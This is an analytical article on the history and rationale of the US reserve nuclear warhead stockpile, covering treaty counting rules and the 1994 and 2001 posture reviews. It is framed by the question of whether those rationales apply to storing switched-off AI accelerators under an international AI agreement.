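# Technical and geopolitical reasons for keeping reserve nuclear warheads in the United States, and whether they apply to stored AI accelerators

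## What the warhead reserve is and what it insures against

The United States keeps about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the yearly count in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, puts about 1,770 of them as deployed and about 1,930 as stored, meaning they are neither on missiles nor at bomber bases. Officials call the stored warheads the "hedge," which means the same as "reserve." The reserve has been deliberate policy since a 1994 Defense Department review. It insures against technical failure, such as a defect that disables a delivery system or every warhead of one type, and against geopolitical change, originally a hostile turn by Russia and later also by another power.

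States may face a similar choice about AI accelerators, which are processors built mainly for training and running AI models. Accelerators perform many multiplications at once, and the best-known kinds are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would have states switch off surplus accelerators and keep them at declared sites, where the other parties could check that they stay there and stay off. Whether either reason for keeping spare warheads also justifies storing accelerators instead of destroying them depends on what exactly the warheads are for, which in turn depends on how the United States stores, counts and loads them.

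### How a warhead leaves service

A deployed warhead is either on a missile in a silo or submarine, or in storage at a bomber base where crews could quickly load it onto a plane. When crews take a warhead off its missile and put it into storage, it becomes non-deployed. Its readiness then depends largely on its supply of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the first stage of the explosion in modern American warheads. Half of the tritium decays in a little over twelve years, so technicians have to replace the bottles that hold it on a schedule. A non-deployed warhead that is still "active" keeps its tritium bottle and stays on that schedule, and crews could put it back on a missile largely as it is.

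An "inactive" warhead is stored without its tritium bottle, according to *Reductions without Regret* (Swegle and Tincher, 2013). This saves tritium and labor, but readying the warhead later takes time, because technicians must install a fresh bottle, and possibly other parts that age, before it will work as designed. Both active and inactive warheads belong to the military stockpile, and the reserve consists of both kinds.

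When a warhead is retired, it leaves the stockpile and passes into the custody of the Energy Department, but it may remain a complete weapon for years. Most retired warheads are stored in an underground complex at Kirtland, south of Albuquerque, until workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas take them apart. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year on average in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023. They estimate that about 1,342 retired warheads are still intact, which would take about nineteen years to dismantle at the 2023 rate. Some parts of dismantled warheads are stored, and others are used in new weapons. The B61-12 bomb, for example, has a modified version of the nuclear assembly from an older model, the B61-4.

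A warhead that a president has "cut" can be several steps away from being destroyed. With some work, crews can move a warhead from deployed to active to inactive status and back again. When the government retires a warhead, it stops planning to use it. Once crews dismantle the warhead, the government would have to build it again to use it.

### What the treaties counted

Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow limited weapons at the deployed end of this sequence. The last of them, New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and limited launchers (missile silos, submarine missile tubes and heavy bombers). It did not limit stored warheads. The table compares the 2026 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues with the New START rules.

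| Location or status | Estimated warheads, early 2026 | Treatment under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | Every warhead counted |
| Submarine-launched missiles | about 970 | Every warhead counted |
| Bomber bases in the United States | about 300 | One warhead per bomber, whatever the base held |
| Air bases in Europe | about 100 | Outside the limits |
| Reserve | about 1,930 | Outside the limits |
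| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | about 1,342 | Outside the limits |

Negotiators had practical reasons for drawing the line there. Silos and submarines are large, slow to build and visible to satellites, and inspectors can check how many warheads a missile carries by looking at its front end. A warhead in a bunker is small and easy to move, and its design is secret. To verify a limit on stored warheads, inspectors would have to enter the storage sites and confirm that each container held a real warhead without learning how it was made. Negotiators worried about a surprise attack would also have seen little gain in such a limit, since a warhead cannot hit anything without a launcher. Even verifying limits on launchers and deployed warheads took a lot of checking. The two sides had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications under New START before its verification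 arrangements broke down.

The line between deployed and reserve warheads has moved from treaty to treaty. Under START I, signed in 1991, each missile counted as a set number of warheads, depending on its type. Swegle and Tincher trace the distinction between deployed and non-deployed warheads to the Moscow Treaty of 2002, under which the deployed total included warheads on missiles in their launchers and all weapons at bomber bases, whether or not they were loaded on aircraft. This was apparently mainly an American reading. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* describes it as a special counting rule that Russia did not use, and points out that it left out hundreds of warheads stored at the two missile submarine bases and the three land-based missile bases, so a warhead could drop out of the count while staying on the same base.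 New START narrowed the count again by counting each bomber as one warhead, however many cruise missiles were stored at its base.

This last rule accounts for most of the gap between official and independent figures. In its last treaty declaration, for March 1, 2023, the United States reported 1,419 deployed warheads, about 350 fewer than the independent estimate of 1,770. The estimate includes some 400 weapons at bomber bases and in Europe, whereas the treaty total counted only one warhead for each bomber.

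These rules permitted the reserve. If a submarine-launched missile carries eight warheads and the Navy removes four, the treaty total falls by four, and the removed warheads go into a bunker where no limit applies. Both governments can truthfully report a reduction, and the Navy can reverse it. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, so deployed warheads are now free of treaty limits too. Washington wants a new agreement that includes China, but Beijing has so far refused, according to stol.it's *USA sprechen mit Russland und China über atomare Abrüstung*, a German-language news report from October 2026.

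The figure of 1,930 is uncertain because it is an estimate of the stockpile minus an estimate of deployed warheads, and an error in either would change it. The stockpile estimate is well supported, since the government disclosed a total of 3,748 for September 2023, but it has published no treaty count of deployed warheads since May of that year. Several hundred of the warheads now in reserve are also due for retirement before 2030. The number already retired is the least certain. The Ukrainian news site Fakty, in *Ядерна зброя США* (2026), gives an Energy Department figure of about 2,000, which is about one and a half times the independent estimate.

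### Spares, defects and hostile turns

Testing military equipment uses some of it up, so the United States would store some warheads even if nobody feared a defect or a new Cold War. The Air Force plans to buy 659 of its new Sentinel missiles and deploy 400, with the other 259 for test launches and spares. Warheads need a similar but smaller margin because each year the weapons laboratories withdraw a few of each type for inspection and do not return all of them to service. Planners can calculate this margin in advance by multiplying yearly use by years of service. The reserve proper is for events that planners cannot schedule and that may never happen.

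Ordinary spares do not protect against a design defect. If 400 warheads of one type each have an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, four will fail on average, and ten spares will almost always be enough. But if all 400 contain the same adhesive, and it turns brittle after thirty years, either none will fail or all will. Ten spares of the same type would be useless, since they contain the adhesive too. Only warheads of another design would help, and about as many would be needed as were lost. A shared defect of this kind is called a type failure, and it is the main risk behind the technical-failure rationale for the reserve.

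The remedy for a failed warhead type is to substitute other warheads. American strategic forces have three legs: land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The land-based Minuteman III carries either the W78 or the W87 warhead. If the W78 failed, crews could replace it with W87s from storage, as far as the supply allowed. Alternatively, the Navy could make up the loss by loading more warheads on its submarines. Shifting to a different leg is also the only remedy if the missile itself is at fault. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, one of the Defense Department's periodic reviews of nuclear policy, gave the ability to shift between legs as a reason for having all three. As quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it said they allowed for "hedging against potential technical problems or vulnerabilities." In either case, the aim is to restore the previous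 number of working warheads. The pace depends on whether the substitutes are active or inactive, and on how quickly crews can get to the missiles.

The reserve also insures against a more hostile world, in which every warhead works but the president wants more of them ready for use. The military would then upload reserve warheads, which means loading them onto missiles or bombers that carry fewer than they can. Each of the 400 deployed Minuteman missiles now carries one warhead, and those fitted for the W78 could carry two or three. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 800 warheads are available for the Minuteman force, twice the number now deployed on it.

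Bombers would be the quickest to load, since many of their weapons are already at the base. Submarines would have to come into port first. Crews would have to visit the land-based missiles silo by silo, and some of the missiles would need a new payload bus, the part that holds several warheads and releases them one by one. According to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, how long that would take and what it would cost are open questions.

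In *Hedging and Strategic Stability*, a Federation of American Scientists essay with figures from about 2014, Anna Péczeli estimated that the United States could expand its whole force from roughly 2,100 deployed warheads to more than 4,000 in about three years. It then had around 2,500 warheads in reserve and loaded only four or five on each submarine missile, which had room for eight. That total is now out of reach, because the whole stockpile is smaller than 4,000. Her timescale is still useful, since it indicates that a full upload takes years and is therefore a better response to a lasting change in relations than to a sudden crisis. A partial upload could be faster, and Kristensen and colleagues think that several hundred warheads could go back onto launchers now that New START has lapsed.

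Insuring against technical failure and insuring against geopolitical change require reserves of different sizes. For example, a country might have 300 missiles that each carry one warhead but have room for three, with type A on 200 of them and type B on the other 100. Either type fits any missile. To keep all 300 missiles armed if either type fails, the country needs 200 spare Bs and 100 spare As, a reserve of 300. To fill every empty place if the geopolitical situation worsens, it needs 600. The first number depends on how many warheads of each type are deployed, and the second on how much room the launchers have and how large a force the president might one day want.

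Péczeli reports that the military regards the reserve as a force for responding to geopolitical change, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains warheads, regards it as a safeguard for an aging arsenal. Both advise the president on its size. Russia has less reason to care about the distinction, since a warhead stored in case the W78 proves defective looks the same from outside as one stored for upload. Péczeli feared that Russian planners would see the whole reserve as a means of overturning parity, and that the reserve would hinder further reductions.

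A country has less need to store finished warheads if it can quickly build new ones. During the Cold War, American factories turned out new designs so steadily that they could replace the entire stockpile within a few years, and the country's reserves were small. Russia has kept production lines that, according to Péczeli, could make hundreds of new weapons a year, so it has had much less need for a reserve. At the start of the 1990s, the United States closed several of its warhead plants and stopped nuclear testing. After that, it could not readily replace a warhead taken off a missile.

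## The 1994 review: lead in reductions, but keep a reserve

On October 29, 1993, President Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, announced a full review of American nuclear policy, the first in fifteen years. William Arkin, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons* (1994), traced the order to a complaint from Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who told Clinton that spring that American attack submarines were still patrolling near Russian waters. Aspin's instructions left open whether Cold War deterrence suited the new dangers. Eleven months later, the Pentagon announced that it would deploy about as many warheads as the previous administration had planned and keep thousands more in reserve.

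### How the military won the argument

Six working groups were to study the role of nuclear weapons, the size of the force, its operations, its safety, and its effect on proliferation and on relations with the former Soviet states. A five-member steering group oversaw them. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense, and Major General John Admire of the Joint Staff co-chaired it and planned to have a final report ready for the president by June 1994.

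*The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review* (2005), a history that draws on the participants' letters and memos, describes how the plan soon ran into trouble. Officers at Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, had collected background information on Carter and believed that his long-term aim was "complete denuclearization." In January Admire wrote to Carter, his co-chair, that the services were worried about how the steering group would handle the working groups' findings. Carter responded with a faster timetable, which made matters worse.

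Carter proposed retiring all the land-based missiles, taking the bombers out of the nuclear role and keeping ten submarines, with 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States accepted a limit of 1,550 sixteen years later, in New START, but kept all three legs of its nuclear force. In 1994 the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps protested in a joint letter that Carter had pushed his own idea instead of following the working group on forces. Opponents in Congress made speeches and wrote to the president. Admiral Henry Chiles, the head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in April that he did not want to pre-empt the review, but then said that keeping three legs "remains appropriate." One civilian participant said afterwards that the military officials "knew the lay of the land" and the civilians did not.

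The working groups fell apart in early summer. Chiles had his own advisers write a six-page paper on what the force should look like and sent it to General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thanked him for his "perspective on hedging against future uncertainty." According to *The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review*, the final decisions combined this paper with studies Strategic Command had made in 1993. By then, William Perry had succeeded Aspin. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won't Revamp Nuclear Arms Policies* reported that Perry had changed an earlier version of the plan to keep more warheads.

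Pentagon officials briefed Clinton on September 16, 1994. He signed a directive approving the force on September 21, and Perry announced it the next day. The Pentagon never published a final report. The public record consists of a press release, slides, transcripts of briefings and a chapter in the department's next annual report.

### What Perry announced

Perry told reporters that the United States would lead in reducing nuclear weapons, within limits that provided a "hedge against the reversal of reform in Russia" (Carey, 1994, *U.S. Adopting New Nuclear Weapons Policy*). The fullest official text, the annual-report chapter *Nuclear Posture Review* (Department of Defense, 1995), has a section headed "Lead but hedge." The United States would lead by setting an example to other states. The department pointed out that it had cut the arsenal by 59 percent since 1988, and it now gave up two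 of its five types of nonstrategic (shorter-range) weapon.

Hedging meant keeping a force that "could support weapons levels greater than those called for under START II." The United States and Russia had signed that treaty in 1993 but had not yet ratified it. It would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads, with no more than 1,750 on submarines and only one on each land-based missile. In *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-30* (1994), Clinton approved a force with "flexibility to reconstitute or reduce further," where reconstituting meant returning to a larger force, mainly by upload. Neither the directive nor the department's chapter sets a number of reserve warheads.

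The force was to have 14 submarines instead of 18, all armed with the newer Trident II missile. It was also to have 66 B-52 bombers, 20 B-2s, and 450 or 500 Minuteman III missiles, while the B-1 bomber was to lose its nuclear role. Arkin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that these reductions cut almost no capability. His objection holds for the submarines. The earlier plan was for 18 submarines with 24 missiles each and four warheads per missile, or 1,728 warheads. The new plan was for 14 submarines with five warheads per missile, or 1,680. The Pentagon acknowledged that it had not changed the total number of warheads it planned to keep under START II. It planned to carry them on fewer submarines and bombers.

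### Where the reserve warheads came from

The reserve did not require new warheads. *The Unruly Hedge*, a 2001 article by Kristensen based on declassified papers, explains that warheads were left over because arms-control treaties had required the two sides to destroy missiles and bombers but not the warheads they carried. The article dates the idea of a reserve to the late 1980s, so Chiles's advisers did not invent it, but the 1994 review made it formal policy.

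Submarines were a large source of reserve warheads. In 2001 the Navy still had 18 submarines with eight warheads on each missile, for a total of 3,456. To reach the planned 1,680, it would have to remove nearly 1,800, and Kristensen expected most of these to go into the reserve. About a thousand would come from the missiles that stayed in service, leaving three empty places on each. The rest would come from the four submarines that were leaving the nuclear force.

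On land, START II would have had the same effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Purpose of START II*, the treaty required the United States to eliminate its Peacekeeper missiles but allowed it to keep the Minuteman III if each missile carried one warhead instead of three. The Air Force could then move the Peacekeeper's newer W87 warheads to the Minuteman and store the older W78s they replaced.

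The Pentagon gave no breakdown of the reserve, but outsiders could work one out from the number of empty places. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had long published estimates of the arsenal, did so on the day of Perry's announcement in *Clinton Buys Pentagon's "Cold War Lite" Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1994). The table follows the paper's projection for 2003.

| Launchers | Deployed warheads under START II | Reserve warheads for upload |
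|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missiles | 500 | 1,000 |
| Trident II submarine missiles | 1,680 | 1,000 |
| Bombers | about 1,350 | 1,500 |
| Total | about 3,500 | 3,500 |

Elsewhere in the same release, the council put the Minuteman reserve at up to 700, which brings the total down to 3,200. With either figure, the United States would have roughly one strategic warhead in reserve for every one deployed. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) gave a higher estimate of up to 5,000 warheads in reserve, possibly because it included warheads for which no launcher had room. By that count, the United States would own about 10,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds under a treaty that allowed it to deploy 3,500 strategic ones.

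### Russia first, defects second

The geopolitical rationale comes first in the 1994 documents. The Department of Defense said its planning required an effective deterrent within the START limits and the ability to add forces if "currently positive trends" reversed. It warned that a shift of power in Moscow to "arch-conservatives" could bring back the nuclear threat "literally overnight."

This is a weak argument for stored warheads, because they take too long to load to meet a sudden threat. Deployed warheads would have to do that, and the department had already tested the size of its deployed force against a hostile Russia. But that size rested on the assumption that Russia would ratify START II and carry it out, and the reserve could insure against that assumption proving wrong. If Russia turned hostile and also kept or rebuilt a larger arsenal, 3,500 deployed warheads might no longer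 be enough, and the United States would need a way to match the buildup as it happened.

John Deutch, Perry's deputy, gave a better reason to expect such a buildup. As Carey reported, he thought Russia was too poor to rebuild the Soviet Union's conventional forces, even under a hostile government, but rebuilding warheads would be cheaper and quicker. A hostile Russia would therefore probably rearm with nuclear weapons first.

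The difference in production capacity made this more worrying. The United States halted warhead production in 1992. Russian warheads were designed for shorter lives, so Russia had to keep larger factories running to replace them, and Kristensen cited an estimate that these could probably make more than 1,000 warheads a year. At that rate, Russia could have produced as many warheads in three and a half years as the Natural Resources Defense Council counted in the American reserve. The United States could have produced none without first reopening its plants, so any quick addition to its force had to come from storage. The estimate is limited evidence about 1994, because it comes from a Pentagon advisory board's report of October 1998 and describes what the factories could make, which a nearly bankrupt government might not have been able to afford. Still, the imbalance was real, and the next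 review, in 2001, proposed restoring American production so that fewer stored warheads would be needed.

In its 1995 chapter, the department presented technical failure mainly as a reason for keeping all three legs of the triad. It wrote that "hedging against system failure of a leg" was a primary reason for the triad, whether the cause was a faulty missile, a faulty warhead or a technical breakthrough by an adversary. It gave the same kind of reason for replacing older missiles on four submarines, because age-related faults could otherwise have disabled missiles carrying 40 percent of all submarine warheads. Both measures guard against failure by diversifying or renewing deployed weapons. The chapter does not mention keeping a stock of warheads in case one type failed.

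Military planners had nevertheless thought about how a leg might fail. The Phoenix Study, which Strategic Air Command made in September 1991, shortly before Strategic Command replaced it, described three cases, as Kristensen recounts:

- Communications could break down, so that the land-based missiles had to sit through a full attack before anyone could launch them.
- A breakthrough in satellite sensing could make the ocean transparent and expose the submarines.
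- A design flaw could disable the Minuteman III or the Trident II, or the warheads on them.

In each case, crews would draw on the reserve for replacements or extra loading. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) traces a line from this study through Strategic Command's 1993 study to the 1994 review. So technical failure was part of the planners' rationale for a reserve, though only a flaw in the warheads themselves would be a type failure.

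The makeup of the reserve also suggests that it was meant more for enlarging the force than for replacing defective warheads. In the council's projection, the W76 would be the most numerous deployed warhead, with 1,280 on submarines, and the 1,000 reserve warheads for submarines would also be W76s. A defect shared by all W76s would disable the reserve too. The reserve W76s could replace the other submarine warhead, the W88, but the Navy planned to deploy only 400 of those, so the remaining 600 would be useful only for enlarging the force. On land, 500 of the stored W78s could replace 500 failed W87s, but the other 500 could go onto missiles only if the United States abandoned START II, which allowed each Minuteman a single warhead.

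That does not prove that anyone designed the reserve for upload alone, because its warheads were the ones that happened to come off launchers, and the government was no longer making others. But Kristensen also concluded from the declassified documents that most of the reserve was there to enlarge the force if Russia or another nuclear power became a threat, with a smaller part kept in case deployed weapons failed and the smallest part to replace warheads used up in routine tests.

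### Whether the reserve made Russia safer or more dangerous

The Natural Resources Defense Council called the policy "Cold War Lite." It argued that if the danger was nationalists taking over the Russian arsenal, Washington should speed up the destruction of warheads so that a nationalist government would inherit as few as possible. The United States was already paying to help Russia dismantle weapons through the Nunn-Lugar program. The Pentagon wanted that work to continue while it kept the ability to restore its own force, and the council did not expect the Russians to be enthusiastic about such a one-sided arrangement. The council proposed a START II protocol under which both sides would dismantle all their reserve and retired warheads, with verification.

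This objection is strong because a reserve held against Russian rearmament gives Russia a reason to keep the means to rearm. Deutch came close to conceding the point when he told reporters that how the United States handled its nuclear weapons would influence how Russia handled its own. But the council's remedy depended on knowing what Russia had, and the National Academy of Sciences noted that estimates of the Russian stockpile could be wrong by several thousand warheads. The United States could have dismantled its whole reserve and still not have known whether Russia had done the same. The academy recommended immediately starting to monitor warheads and their dismantlement, since even imperfect checks would reduce the uncertainty.

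Officials defended the reserve as a precaution for an unsettled period. When Perry made his announcement, even START I had not entered into force, because Ukraine had yet to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Perry told reporters that Russia was visibly behind schedule in its reductions, according to the Los Angeles Times. The following February, Chiles told the Senate that the country needed a hedge against unwelcome developments (Chiles 1995, *Managing a Stable Strategic Drawdown*). The warhead plants were also idle, so the government could not quickly rebuild dismantled warheads if Russia became less friendly, but it could dismantle stored ones later if relations stayed good.

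That argument supports keeping warheads for a few uncertain years, but not indefinitely. The Pentagon did not say what would have to happen in Russia before it would give up the warheads, or what would justify using them. *Conditions for Ratifying START II*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticized the administration for requiring a hedge against a breakdown in arms control without specifying what steps should follow one.

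### The pledge to make reductions irreversible

On May 10, 1995, Clinton and Yeltsin promised to negotiate agreements on the "transparency and irreversibility" of nuclear reductions. According to Kristensen, Clinton had two motives. He wanted to know what was happening to the thousands of warheads Russia was taking out of service, which thieves might steal or a hostile state might buy. He also wanted to respond to states without nuclear weapons, which were pressing the nuclear powers to do more about disarmament as a conference in New York on whether to extend the NPT entered its last two days.

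A reduction is irreversible if a government cannot undo it by taking warheads out of storage. To keep the pledge, each side would probably have had to open its stored warheads to inspection and then destroy them. Yet that same spring Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 37, a secret document on arms control after START II, which set out four "first principles": deterrence, stability, equivalence and hedge. Under the hedge principle, officials were to protect the American ability to reverse the cuts, despite Clinton's public promise that neither side could reverse them.

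In a September 1996 paper, Strategic Command's planners turned the four principles into a negotiating position. The Nautilus Institute's *White Paper Post-Start II Arms Control* (2001) summarizes that paper from a declassified copy. The planners set five objectives and labeled each with the principles it served. One, labeled equivalence and stability, was to "reduce and eliminate" both countries' non-deployed warheads. Another, labeled hedge, was to protect the American missiles, submarines and bombers, because no new ones were planned and "it's important to retain as many of the existing ones as possible." The planners also advised against going below 2,000 to 2,500 strategic weapons and wanted no warheads eliminated until both sides had exchanged detailed, verifiable figures on their stockpiles.

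Kristensen considered the two objectives inconsistent, and attributed this to Strategic Command treating arms control as a way to keep an advantage. A more generous reading is that a command that had to choose could sensibly give up spare warheads and keep its launchers. In 1996 the United States was planning no new submarine, missile or bomber, so a scrapped launcher would have been even harder to replace than a warhead. But if both countries had destroyed all their stored warheads, the United States could have filled the empty places on its launchers only by making warheads again. The two objectives were therefore consistent only if some stored warheads were kept.

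Clinton eventually proposed partial elimination. At Helsinki in March 1997, he and Yeltsin agreed that a further treaty, START III, would for the first time include measures to destroy warheads. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-66* (1998) set the American terms. Each side would dismantle between 500 and 1,000 warheads of its choice under monitoring. That would have removed at most a fifth of a reserve of up to 5,000. The directive builds on the principles of Directive 37 but drops "hedge" from the list, which now includes deterrence, stability, equivalence, verification and the safety of Russian weapons.

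The same directive was much stricter about Russia's capacity to rearm. It called for constraints on Moscow's ability to "rapidly reconstitute its nuclear forces" and for Russia to close or convert two or three of its four known warhead assembly plants by 2000. This looks like a double standard, since the American reserve was meant for rapid reconstitution. It also reflects the difference in production capacity. The United States would have lost more than Russia under a treaty that eliminated stored warheads but ignored the factories, and less under one that closed factories but left the stored warheads alone. Reductions could become irreversible for both countries only if the treaty covered warheads and factories together.

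### The bomber that could change back

The Pentagon kept the B-1 bomber's removal from nuclear missions reversible. When Perry announced the review, Deutch assured a Senate committee that "we would have no nuclear capability maintained for the B-1 bomber." But Kristensen found in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act that the review had allowed the whole B-1 fleet to return to a nuclear role. The aircraft left the nuclear war plan on October 1, 1997. A year later the Air Force approved a "Nuclear Rerole Plan" for returning it to nuclear missions within six months. Mechanics continued to maintain the plane's protection against nuclear effects, and Strategic Command kept spare B61 and B83 bombs for it in the active part of the reserve.

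The United States made the B-1 a conventional bomber partly because of how the treaties counted warheads. START I counted each B-1 as one bomb, or 91 for the fleet. START II would have counted each as 16, or almost 1,500 in total, which was more than two-fifths of the 3,500 warheads the United States could deploy. As a conventional bomber, the B-1 didn't count toward the limit. The Air Force also saved the cost of nuclear exercises and inspections for its crews. The change was legal because START II included a right to change a bomber's role once. Deutch's assurance is harder to defend. The B-1 needed six months to return to nuclear duty, so it was no nuclear threat in a sudden crisis, but it still had a nuclear capability that the United States was maintaining.

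The National Academy of Sciences reported that Russian opponents of START II gave the risk of breakout, a fast return to a larger force using stored warheads, as a major reason for opposing ratification. They had other reasons too. To match the United States, Russia would have had to build more than 500 new single-warhead missiles that it could hardly afford, and the prospect of NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe alarmed many Russians. The reserve was therefore only one of several obstacles to ratification, but it helped delay START III, the first treaty that would have required either country to destroy warheads. In his 1998 directive, Clinton refused to open formal talks on START III until Russia had ratified START II.

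## The 2001 review: production capacity in place of stored warheads

On November 13, 2001, without waiting for START III, George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. On December 31, the Pentagon sent Congress a new Nuclear Posture Review. The review was classified, but long passages leaked and circulate as the Defense Department's *Nuclear Posture Review [Excerpts]* (2002). Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave a public account in his 2002 annual report, which the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, reprinted in its *From the Archive*.

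The Pentagon kept the reserve and gave the name "responsive force" to the warheads it would hold ready for loading. It also argued that the United States could store far fewer warheads once it could build them quickly.

### A reserve for dangers that give warning

Planners sorted dangers by how much warning the country would have. Immediate dangers already existed, such as a North Korean attack on South Korea or a confrontation over Taiwan. Unexpected dangers would come suddenly, such as a hostile group seizing power in a country with nuclear weapons. The deployed force had to be large enough for both, because crews would have no time to load more warheads. Potential dangers, such as a new hostile alliance with nuclear weapons, would develop slowly enough for the United States to see them coming and load warheads from the responsive force.

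This fixed a weakness in the 1994 argument, which had relied partly on stored warheads to meet a sudden threat. The Defense Department now said that bombs could leave storage in days or weeks, but that adding warheads to land-based missiles could take up to a year for one squadron of 50 missiles. The responsive force therefore only had to be available "in weeks, months, or even years."

The same warheads would replace deployed ones that proved unreliable. The department planned to keep some W78s and W87s for this purpose, and to leave both types on the Minuteman for diversity. Rumsfeld pointed out that the large number of warhead types in the Cold War arsenal had limited the harm any one defect could do. A smaller force with fewer types would need more reliable weapons.

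The administration also said that it would stop planning around the "Russian threat" and prepare for dangers from unspecified countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nuclear Posture Review* (2002). In the leaked passages, however, officials listed North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya as possible opponents in any kind of contingency, and China in an immediate or potential one. They described a nuclear contingency involving Russia as "plausible" but "not expected."

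The United States did not need a reserve of thousands of warheads to deter North Korea and the four Middle Eastern and North African states. Between them they had at most a few nuclear weapons, and 1,700 deployed warheads were more than enough. Only a country with a large arsenal, or the means to build one, could make the United States need more. Officials acknowledged this in a paragraph marked secret, writing that the United States might have to revise its force levels if relations with Russia became much worse. In public, Rumsfeld wrote more vaguely of the "re-emergence of a hostile peer competitor," which still mainly meant Russia.

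In 1994 the United States was hedging against the failure of reform in Russia, so the geopolitical rationale for the reserve would have lapsed if reform had succeeded. The 2001 review gave a vaguer rationale, that the future was uncertain. No event could show that this had stopped being true, so there was no longer a condition under which the reserve could end.

Officials went back to naming countries in September 2008, when the Defense and Energy Departments' *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* described Russian and Chinese modernization at length. Kristensen noted in *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era “Lead and Hedge” Strategy* that a 2007 version had named neither country.

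### What stayed in storage

The limit of 1,700 to 2,200, which the Moscow Treaty made binding in 2002, applied only to "operationally deployed" warheads. To reach it, the Pentagon would make the cuts in Peacekeeper missiles and submarines that it had planned in the 1990s, and remove warheads from the remaining missiles and bombers. It also stopped counting the warheads of the two submarines that would usually be in overhaul.

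The department said much less about where the removed warheads would go. According to the Arms Control Association, Pentagon official J. D. Crouch told reporters in January 2002 that some would be destroyed and others would join the responsive force, but that there were "no final decisions" on how many. The table compares the association's estimate of the inactive reserve with the figures in the leaked review.

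| Category | Early 2002 | Plan for 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally deployed strategic warheads | about three times the 2012 plan | 1,700–2,200 |
| All active warheads, deployed and stored | almost 8,000 | about 5,000 |
| Inactive warheads | about 2,500 | undecided |

The figure of 5,000 follows from the department's plan to retire about 3,000 active warheads or make them inactive. It implies that roughly 3,000 of the remaining active warheads would not count as deployed. Not all of these were a strategic reserve, since the active stockpile also included spares and well over a thousand shorter-range weapons. Still, the United States would have kept more active warheads off its strategic launchers than on them.

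Some of the inactive warheads were in storage only because the nuclear plants could not dismantle them fast enough. The department expected the size of the inactive stockpile to depend on how many warheads the plants could refurbish or dismantle, which was then about 350 a year in total. At that rate, dismantling 3,000 warheads would have taken more than eight years, even if the plants refurbished none.

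### Factories as insurance

Rumsfeld presented the new policy as a "New Triad." The first part combined the old triad of missiles, submarines and bombers with non-nuclear weapons. The second was missile defenses, and the third was a responsive infrastructure, meaning laboratories and factories that could design, build and repair weapons quickly.

The United States had relied on such factories during the Cold War. The Defense and Energy Departments described the modern reserve as "a direct result" of losing them, beginning with the closure of the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado in 1989. That loss explains why the country keeps spare warheads in case of technical failure, but it doesn't fully explain the reserve, since many of the stored warheads were left over from arms-control cuts.

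In 2001 the factories were in poor condition. A modern warhead has two stages. In the first, explosives compress a plutonium core called a pit, and the energy released sets off the second stage, called the secondary. The United States could not make pits for use in weapons, and the Defense Department estimated that restoring the ability to make complete secondaries at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee would take at least seven or eight years. Because a warhead needs both parts, production could not resume until the country could make both.

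### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The weapons laboratories were keeping old warheads in service by refurbishing them, but each refurbishment introduced small changes. After several rounds, a warhead might differ noticeably from the design that engineers had tested underground, and with testing suspended, nobody could explode one to check that it still worked. Cold War designers had also left small margins for error to save weight.

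The Bush administration responded with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would do the same military job as the warheads it replaced but with wider margins, so that an aging part or a slight manufacturing error would matter less. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American warheads, competed to design it from May 2005 to March 2006. Their directors believed they could certify it with computer models and non-nuclear experiments.

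Supporters expected the new warhead to allow a smaller reserve. It would make a type failure less likely, and building it would give the factories steady work, so they could still respond if a failure occurred. The departments wrote that once enough of the new warheads were in service, the government could retire "some or all" of the warheads it kept for reliability.

One difficulty with this argument was that an untested new design may have an undiscovered defect. In a 1987 report to Congress, which NIPP also reprinted, three Livermore scientists wrote that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, although engineers had considered each one reliable when it entered service. The scientists were arguing against a test ban and describing older designs with smaller margins. But the United States would still have been wise to keep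 the old warheads until it had years of experience with the new ones. The departments allowed for "inadvertent defects" and expected to learn about them only after several years of production and service. The program would therefore have added a new kind of warhead to the stockpile well before the government could retire the reserve.

Congress rejected the warhead and, according to Kristensen, wanted a comprehensive review of nuclear policy before it would consider producing new warheads on an industrial scale. The 2008 paper was an attempt to supply the reasoning, but he found that the only way it offered to make further reductions was to build the new warhead.

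The technical case was also not urgent, because the departments were asking Congress to pay to fix problems they expected but had not yet seen. They still judged the existing stockpile safe, secure and reliable, and their best estimate of a pit's minimum life had risen to between 85 and 100 years.

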